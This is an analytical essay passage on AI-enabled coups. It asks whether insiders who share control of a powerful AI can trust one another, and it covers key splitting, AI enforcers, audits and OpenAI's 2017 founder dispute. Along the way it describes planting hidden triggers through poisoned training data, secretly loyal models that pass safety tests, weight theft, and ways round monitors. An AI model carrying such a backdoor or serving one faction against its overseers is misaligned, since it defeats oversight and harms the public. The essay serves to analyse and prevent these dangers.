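Rules can fail in combination even when everyone obeys them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes an imaginary computing system that five AI agents run for a government. The government has ordered one program to stop, and no agent can restart it alone. But the rules allow the agent that schedules work to classify the program as critical and make a standby copy. The agent that keeps services running may then start that copy, because the stop order covers only copies that existed when the government issued it. Of the 31 possible groups of agents, counting single agents, 10 can defeat the stop, either in this way or by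 having a cyber-defence agent flag the official behind the order as unauthorised.

Four offices each approved one of the emergency powers that make this possible. None of the powers is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. Sahoo and Shenk did the analysis by hand on an invented system, so it cannot show how often real systems have such gaps. But partners could make the same mistake if they approved one another's requests one at a time without checking what each colleague could already do.

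Sahoo and Shenk also count a backup as independent only if the people it is supposed to check cannot alter anything it relies on. A partner's emergency off-switch fails this test if he has to log in through an identity system that his rival runs.

### Splitting a key

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can use them. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into parts so that any group of parts of a chosen size can be used to recover it, while fewer reveal nothing about it.

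Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five partners should be able to recover it. Someone picks a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = x² + 2x + 7, and gives each partner one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three partners can work out where it crosses the axis. Two partners cannot, because curves of this type that pass through their two points can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that two partners cannot even narrow down the possibilities.

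Whoever picked the curve knows the key. Anyone who watches three partners reassemble the key also learns it, and can keep a copy to use without them. Cryptographers can avoid both problems by having the partners generate their parts jointly and having each partner use his part to do some of the decryption, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research used such a system for its own election in 2025, as Schneier (2025) describes in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three, so that no two could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. Nobody could read the result, and the association voided the election. In a statement reproduced in a mailing-list post titled *When your security is too secure*, the association called the loss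 "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". For the repeat election, it chose a rule under which any two of the three trustees could decrypt the votes. This protected the election against another lost key but made it possible for two trustees to collude.

### Five key-holders

Five insiders who share an AI face the same choice. Suppose that each holds one part of the key, that they divide everything equally, and that any group with enough parts to command the AI can also use it to expel the rest. For the last column of the table, suppose also that each holder independently has a 2 per cent chance in any year of losing their part or dying with it.

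| Parts needed to act | How many partners the others can expel | How many must refuse to block an action | Yearly chance that missing parts lock everyone out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 9.6% |

If any three of the five insiders can control the AI together, three can expel the other two and raise their own shares from 20 per cent to about 33. The junta model predicts the same outcome for five near-equals. If the AI still requires three people, the remaining three are safe from one another because each has a veto.

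Three partners are less safe if the rule changes to a simple majority of whoever is left, because two of them could then expel the third. Under that rule, four of the five partners would expel the fifth and stop there, as any five exact equals would in the junta model. A partner deciding whether to join therefore needs to know the rule for a smaller group as well as for five.

The three survivors can unlock the AI, so they can also lock it again under a new key, which makes the two expelled partners' parts of the old key useless. If the old parts still worked, a survivor who fell out with his two colleagues could command the AI with the expelled pair. This would protect him much as letting excluded members vote protects a minority partner in the junta model.

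If all five must agree on every order to the AI, nobody can use it to expel a partner, but any one of them can also block every other order. He might do so on principle, or to demand more than an equal share. If the AI stops working during a deadlock, one stubborn partner can leave all five without protection. If it continues with its last orders, anyone who likes those orders has no reason to agree to new ones.

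Requiring unanimity gives the partners a reason to keep one another alive, as long as each man's part of the key would be lost if he died. But the risk in the last column gives them an equally good reason to keep backups, and whoever finds a backup no longer needs its owner. The key also doesn't protect anyone from ordinary force, since a partner with his own armed guards could imprison the other four and threaten them until they cooperated.

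### An AI that keeps the bargain

Partners could try to avoid both expulsion and deadlock by asking the AI to judge who has broken the agreement. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They write that this "could provide a solution to commitment problems", and cite James Fearon's 1995 article, which explains some wars by states' inability to trust each other's promises.

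The wider argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Institutions have always had to rely on people, who have their own aims, change their minds and die. An institution run by AGI could store its original aims exactly, using the error-correcting codes that already protect computer data, and keep copies in many places. It could also store them in the form of an AI judge that had discussed them at length with the founders and could apply them to cases the founders never considered.

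The AI systems that did the institution's daily work might drift from its aims as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could keep testing them and often reset them to an earlier state. In a hard case, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution that also had overwhelming military and economic power could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

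They argue that this is feasible but do not claim that it is likely. They assume that people can reliably give an AI system a goal and that the institution already has no serious rival. They expect that its founders could take their time testing, start with enough stability for a few decades, and add more later.

A group seizing power would have much less time. Its members most need an enforcer in the first weeks, while they are still building it and any of them might try to rig it in his own favour. Al-Nayif's bargain with the Baathists would have needed a working enforcer within thirteen days.

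The partners also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Saddam gained power largely through appointments that each had an innocent explanation, and an AI judge would have to decide whether a new defence minister was a good choice or a step towards personal rule. It could examine far more evidence than al-Bakr could, and it would have no career to protect. But a partner might honestly disagree with its verdict, and he would then have strong reasons to suspect that a colleague had tampered with the AI.

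Davidson proposes something more modest in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*. As governments and AI companies hand work over to AI systems, he wants them to build those systems to maintain a balance of power. The systems would follow the law and the company's rules, not just the chief executive's commands, and would report suspicious activity to several powerful people. In an army, different people would command different groups of robots, and the head of the chain of command would have to give orders through those people. Davidson thinks such systems might resist misuse better than human staff because they would be harder to intimidate.

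An AI's reports could be as useful as its refusals to the insiders who share it. An AI that told all five whenever one of them made an unusual request would remove some of the doubt that protects a scheming leader in Svolik's theory. But like a council that exposes cheating, it would help only if the partners it warned could still stop the cheater.

### Who installs the system and who can check it

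Most insiders cannot train a model or set up a secure computer system, so one or two partners, or their staff, would install any of these arrangements for everyone. Those people would have the best chance to leave themselves a way back in. The others could hire experts to watch them, but each expert would be one more person who might expose the plot.

A finished AI is harder to check than a lock. Banerjee and Aarne describe four ways a developer can guard against hidden loyalties: securing its computers, examining the training data, testing and inspecting the finished model, and monitoring the model in use. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped, and they recommend monitoring partly because certainty about a model may never be possible.

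A partner could plant a hidden trigger in the AI by tampering with a small amount of its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A model with such a trigger behaves normally in every test that does not contain it. These triggers are crude, and it would be much harder to make a model subtly favour one partner in unforeseen disputes, but the other four would have no test that could rule it out. A digital signature could prove that the weights had not changed since the partners approved them, but not that the model was honest at the time.

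Monitoring would give the partners a better chance of catching a betrayal as it happened. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, OpenAI reports that an AI monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes. People see much less, reviewing roughly thirty summaries a week in one of the arrangements that the study draws on. If five partners each received the monitor's alerts directly, one of them would find it hard to work against the others unnoticed, unless he had trained the monitor.

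### Who trains the next model and who holds the computers

AI developers replace their best models often, so a bargain built into one model soon loses its value unless it also covers the next. If using the current model takes five approvals but one partner alone runs the training of its successor, he can wait for the successor and control it himself. Forethought describes how a chief executive could direct his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and how those systems could then do the same to the generation after them.

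An honest system could also preserve the bargain from one generation of AI to the next. Forethought recommends that AI systems that do AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties. Partners could go further and forbid any training that would change their agreement. They would probably still want a way to correct mistakes, but anyone who could use it could also rewrite the bargain. If a correction required the approval of all five, each partner would again have a veto and could block repairs.

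Splitting the key protects the weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that would encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could release or run the model elsewhere without a key and a third party's approval. It acknowledges that this would not stop the developer from misusing the model on its own machines. Conspirators would also have to find a third party they could all trust with their secret.

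An insider might also avoid the lock by taking an unlocked copy of the model's weights. He could then ignore every approval rule, provided he had enough chips to run the copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists unauthorised copying of the weights among the main dangers of models that developers use internally.

Sahoo and Shenk point out that someone can own hardware without controlling it. Control depends on who can decide in practice which programs run and which stop. In a data centre, that may be a few technicians and the systems they operate. A partner who won over the technicians could shut the others out without their parts of the key.

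The partners could instead divide the computers, so that each had his own site with a copy of the AI. None could then disarm the rest by seizing one building. But each would have sole command of his copy, which would put them in much the same position as Burhan and Hemedti with their two armies.

### Safeguards against any seizure of power

Joint control of this kind would help conspirators keep their promises to one another, but it would not help the people they ruled. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, Davidson says that rule by ten people would still be very bad, but less bad than rule by one, because ten people would hold more moral views and have more room for compromise. The safeguards he favours are meant to stop anyone from seizing power, so they would obstruct the whole group.

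Some developers have published rules of this kind for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Five insiders who planned a coup would have to remove that rule or work around it. They would want an AI that broke the law for the group but treated its members with strict fairness. Whoever retrained the model for them would also have shown that he could change whom it served.

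An insider whose colleagues were shutting him out would learn little from the published rules, which state how a model should behave but not how a particular copy does. If a colleague asked Claude for help against him and Claude refused, he might not find out. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models and said that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

Davidson is particularly concerned about AI models that developers keep without any guardrails, which will do whatever the user asks. He thinks nobody should have access to one. Staff who need a dangerous ability for their work, such as hacking to test security, would get an exception only for that ability. He concedes that a chief executive could get such limits removed, but thinks limits that rarely get in the way may survive, because most people gather power step by step to get things done, without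 planning a coup. Forethought adds that a leader cannot remove some safeguards, such as government oversight, alone.

Outside audits could give an excluded insider more information. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The vice-president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

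The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that met administration officials. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

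An auditor who examined internal controls might notice that a chief executive had cut off his colleagues' access or kept an unmonitored copy of a model for himself. An insider with a seat on the board would probably see the auditor's findings, but a head of security who had just lost his job might not. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could also dismiss its auditor, though an unexplained dismissal would be a warning sign.

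An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. A chief executive could not lawfully cancel an inconvenient audit. But a yearly audit could easily come too late for an excluded insider, who might lose his access in an afternoon.

Both kinds of audit would most help an insider who had done nothing wrong. He could take his suspicions to the auditor, the board or a court, and ask them to compare the records with what his colleagues had told him. A member of a group plotting to seize power would have to admit to the plot to do this, and once the group had taken over the state, the auditors and the courts would answer to the partners who had shut him out.

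## Whether the prospect of betrayal deters an attempt

An insider has a reason to stay out of a plot if he cannot trust his partners and cannot build a machine to enforce their agreement. Some people who worry about AI-enabled coups go further and argue that most insiders would be better off stopping anyone from seizing power.

The bluntest version of this argument comes from a discussion of Forethought's report on the forum LessWrong. One commenter suggested that leaders who took the danger seriously might install their own allies at AI companies, so that any coup would at least come from their side. Another objected that only one person, or a small, tight group, can succeed this way, and "The chance that that's you is tiny." This commenter added that alliances break easily, as happened between OpenAI and effective altruism, a movement that had supplied some of the company's early money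 and several of its directors, and recommended teaming up with everyone else to prevent a coup.

Davidson relies less on betrayal. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he argues that everyone has an interest in preventing a coup because no small group has complete control today, and that people who know the danger can keep one another in check. Forethought's report makes the same appeal to the most powerful leaders, who cannot be sure of ending up on top either. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, says that the heads of AI companies already live comfortably and have a lot to lose. He was thinking of an AI that might turn on the executive who used it, but the executive could lose just as much if a human partner turned on him.

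Davidson does not conclude that the problem will go away without intervention. He guesses that the United States has about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, and puts the risk without AI at perhaps 2 per cent.

### What joining is worth

Suppose five equal partners try to seize power with a 50 per cent chance of success, and success always ends with one of them ruling alone. Each partner then has a 10 per cent chance of ruling, a 40 per cent chance of losing out to another partner after the seizure succeeds, and a 50 per cent chance of failing with the rest, which makes joining a poor bet.

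But past rulers have not purged four partners out of five. The table compares that assumed rate with the recorded purge rates for key plotters under a regime's first leader and for founding members over longer periods.

| Outcome for one partner | One of the five ends up ruling alone | Purges at the key plotters' rate (16.5%) | Purges at the founders' rate (31.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt fails | 50% | 50% | 50% |
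| It succeeds, but he loses out | 40% | 8% | 16% |
| It succeeds and he keeps power | 10%, as sole ruler | 42%, as a partner | 34%, as a partner |

At the key plotters' rate, a partner is six times as likely to lose because the attempt fails as because a colleague later removes him. If he is willing to accept the first risk, the second adds little to it.

How much the prospect of betrayal adds to deterrence depends on what the plotter wants. Suppose sole rule is worth 1 to him and losing everything is worth 0. If he values power in proportion to how much of it he has, a fifth is worth 0.2, so an even chance of a fifth is worth 0.1. A one in ten chance of ruling alone is also worth 0.1. Betrayal moves power from some partners to others without changing the average, so the prospect of it does not deter him.

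The prospect of betrayal matters much more to somebody who mainly wants wealth and safety and values a fifth of the power at 0.9. Joining is worth 0.45 to him if the partners keep their agreement, 0.38 at the key plotters' rate, 0.31 at the founders' rate and only 0.10 if one of them will rule alone. If his present position is worth 0.3, he joins in every case but the last. If it is worth 0.5, as it might be for a rich executive, he refuses even if he trusts his partners completely. Fear of betrayal therefore changes the decision only for people between these extremes, who would join honest partners but not dishonest ones.

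These values assume that quiet exile is as bad as execution, and the recorded rates leave out demotions and cases where partners overthrew their leader. The rates also come from regimes whose rulers still needed soldiers and ministers. If sole command of an AI system removed that need, the results could move towards the first column. The deterrence argument is therefore strongest where one partner could soon do without the others, provided the others realise this.

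### Why people attempt coups anyway

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Hundreds of groups therefore went ahead at roughly even odds, even though they would likely be imprisoned or killed if they failed. An extra 8 per cent chance of losing out afterwards would probably have deterred few of them.

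Nobody has counted the officers who considered a coup and decided against it, so we don't know how many the risks deterred. Many plotters had also already lost their posts, like al-Atta in Sudan, or expected to lose them soon, so they had less to lose than an AI executive would. The attempts do show that some people act despite high risks, and a plot that needs only three or four participants could consist entirely of such people.

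Those who join may also misjudge their chances. Suppose each of the five partners believes he has a 40 per cent chance of becoming ruler if the attempt succeeds. They cannot all be right, since those chances add up to 200 per cent, but each now thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of ruling instead of 10. Someone who believes he is saving the country may not calculate his odds at all. Gus Docker, who interviewed Davidson for the Future of Life Institute Podcast, suggested that the leader of an AI project might slowly convince himself that he had to take over because anyone else would do worse. Davidson agreed, and said that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin probably don't think of themselves as the bad guys.

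An overconfident leader still needs accomplices, and one clear-sighted head of security could refuse him. But the leader chooses whom to approach, and he will look for people who trust him or share his optimism.

Fear of being left out can also push a cautious insider into a plot. The calculation above assumed that he keeps his present position if he refuses. Suppose that the others will go ahead without him, that their chance of success falls only from 50 to 40 per cent, and that he loses everything if they win. Refusing then preserves his position only 60 per cent of the time. The executive who valued that position at 0.5 can expect 0.30 from refusing and 0.38 from joining, if he expects purges at the key plotters' rate. He therefore joins, although he would have refused even honest partners in a plot that could not proceed without him. He still refuses if he expects one man to end up ruling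 alone, since joining is then worth only 0.10.

The same fear that lowers the threshold for striking first within a group can also set rival groups against each other. Another reply in the Forethought discussion points out that the possibility of a human takeover makes winning a race to advanced AI more rewarding and losing it worse, because the loser may be "completely dominated". Davidson's example of a secret loyalty begins with a chief executive who expects the government to take his technology and perhaps misuse it. He has his AI systems build in a back door so that they will refuse orders he disapproves of. At that point he may see the back door as a precaution rather than the start of a coup.

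A frightened insider could instead warn others and try to block every faction at once, as the LessWrong reply recommends. This is the better choice if enough people join him. If he doubts that they will, he may join the plot to avoid ending up on the losing side.

### Seizures that need no partners, or never ask for any

The argument that fear of betrayal deters an attempt does not apply to somebody who can seize power alone, which may become possible once AI can fully replace people in the government and the army. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Davidson distinguishes subverting an existing army from "self-built hard power", in which the plotter builds his own force. If AI systems designed and ran that force, he might have no partners who could betray him.

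An executive with a secretly loyal model would still have to fear discovery. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that any surviving copy of such a model remains incriminating, since somebody with a better test might examine it five years later. He suggests that developers store copies of their models' weights securely, so that an executive could not destroy the evidence. He also expects an army to use hundreds of specialised AI systems in different equipment, and thinks it might be very hard for one company's model to keep secret control of them all.

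Competition between developers could make partners necessary again. Davidson proposes that an army use systems from two companies in the same robot, with one controlling it and the other able to shut it down. A plotter at the first company would then need an accomplice at the second, or some way to corrupt its system. Davidson thinks people from many different companies are unlikely to join the same attempt. An accomplice at a rival company would also have his own AI system and staff, which would make him much harder to discard afterwards than a subordinate.

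A gradual seizure raises a different difficulty, because insiders may never be asked to join. Davidson would be surprised if anybody were planning an AI-enabled coup today, since he expects people to gather power step by step. A colleague who approves a chief executive's request for unrestricted access may be thinking about a product deadline. He doesn't weigh the risk of betrayal, because he doesn't know he is helping anyone seize power. By the time he understands, refusing may be much more dangerous than at the start.

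Davidson proposes teaching directors and senior engineers in advance how such a seizure might develop. He argues that they will then notice when a chief executive moves towards one. Fear of betrayal could strengthen their resolve to resist, but only after somebody recognises that a seemingly routine request is a step towards sole command.

### Whether a likely victim would expose the plot

A plot can also fail because a partner who expects to lose out reports it. On AXRP, Filan imagined OpenAI telling all its employees that it was doing "a bit of a coup" and asking them to keep quiet. Davidson agreed that this would backfire. If each person who knows has an independent 10 per cent chance of talking, a secret gets out 41 per cent of the time when five people share it and 88 per cent when twenty do. A plotter therefore gains from telling few people, and AI systems that do the staff's work would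 let him tell fewer.

An AI developer can force a plotter to tell more people about the plot by hiding its safety testers' work from the people who train the model. Davidson notes that people who plant a secret loyalty in a model could teach it to pass the company's safety tests if they had access to them. Without that access, the plotter may need an accomplice on each team.

A partner will expose a plot in time only if he knows what the others intend and expects to be among the losers. In the five-man example, four will lose out if the attempt succeeds, but none of them knows which four, and anyone who expects to be the exception has a reason to stay silent. The partner also needs someone outside the plot to tell, and evidence that person would believe. A log of unusual access to the weights would be better evidence than a remark made over dinner.

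Someone who learns of a plot may choose not to expose it. Al-Nayif could have reported the Baathists' plan to Iraq's president in July 1968, but he bargained for office instead. Exposing the plot might well have served him better, but he seems to have thought he could handle his new partners.

Davidson encourages employees of AI companies to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, such as growing secrecy about whom the company is training its AI to obey. He also wants them to seek confirmation that nobody could insert a secret loyalty into the AI, even before they suspect anyone. This is good advice for innocent employees, but a partner in the plot would have to incriminate himself. Governments could promise leniency to the first partner who confesses, as competition authorities do with price-fixing cartels. Each partner would then have to worry, until the seizure succeeded,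 that another might confess before him.

### OpenAI's founders and the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit, and four of its founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were discussing a for-profit company that could raise billions of dollars for computing. They argued over how much control Musk should have. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk, he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI releases emails showing Elon Musk asked for control of the company* quotes him as writing that he "would unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would be temporary.

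On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman about their doubts. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning to Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he didn't want such control, but his conduct in the negotiations had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. They were describing the commitment problem, because they expected him to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary" (Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

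Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. A threat to resign that worked in 2017 might have no effect by the time they needed it.

They distrusted Altman as well as Musk. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

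The founders rejected Musk's terms and the talks collapsed. In early October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk's liaison to the company told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats and a commitment to the non-profit. Musk left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year (Legum 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*).

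Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its non-profit origins came to trial in 2026. Altman testified on 12 May that Musk had said he wanted control only in the company's early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman recalled that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he said something about perhaps passing it to his children. Altman was a defendant describing a nine-year-old conversation with his opponent. If his account is accurate, though, the founders could test Musk's promise in a way that members of a junta cannot, by asking him to sign a limit on his control that a court could enforce. His refusal gave them a reason to doubt his spoken promise.

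The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether Musk would have given up control, which nobody can know.

The episode shows that insiders can see years in advance that a partner might gain sole control of advanced AI, and can refuse to help him get it even when he is one of their main sources of money. But these men were negotiating over a lawful company, and refusing put none of them in danger. Sutskever and Brockman also do not seem to have been protecting their own positions. In their full email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, they offered to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to dismiss. They objected to what Musk's control could mean for the world, whereas the deterrence argument relies on self-interest.

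Their fears did not lead them to abandon the project either. They kept building the technology with Altman, whom they had also doubted, and Sutskever voted to dismiss him six years later. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Fear of one man's control had also helped push them into the race. They wrote in their email that they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and in May 2015 Altman had written to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.
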